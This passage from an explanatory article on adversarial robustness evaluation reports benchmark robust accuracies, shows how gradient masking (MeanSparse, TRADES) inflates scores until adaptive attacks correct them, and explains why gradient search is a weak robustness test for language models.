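| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
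| CIFAR-10, 2-norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

These averages include old and weak defences, so they describe the published record better than they describe the best current methods. The rows also use different budgets, so a higher robust accuracy in one row does not mean that its task is easier.

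The choice of attack still affects which model ranks as most robust. Bunzel, who ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy, names a network with an added step called MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features, which makes some gradients uninformative. When testers computed gradients using a smoother approximation of that step, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse appeared to raise accuracy from 42.66% to 44.78%, but an attack fitted to it reduced accuracy to 42.25%. RobustBench lists these lower figures as the best known and, according to its documentation, welcomes stronger attacks and evaluations fitted to a defence.

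Current papers often report weak and strong attacks side by side. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a defended WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 was 60.44% accurate under FGSM, 52.70% under 20-step PGD and less than 50% under the strongest combined attacks. FGSM therefore overstated this network's robustness by more than 10 points, far less than it does for a network with catastrophic overfitting. Established training methods should also be tested this way. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings.

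### Language models

Failed gradient attacks are even weaker evidence of robustness for language models. These models take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, so an attacker can swap a token but cannot change it slightly. In a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, the gradient gives the exact effect of a swap. In a language model, it describes the effect of a tiny change to the numbers that represent a token, whereas a swap replaces all of those numbers at once. The gradient often predicts the effect of a swap poorly, so a search that relies on it can miss harmful inputs. Carlini and colleagues add that defences developed for images are often harder to apply to language because its inputs are discrete.
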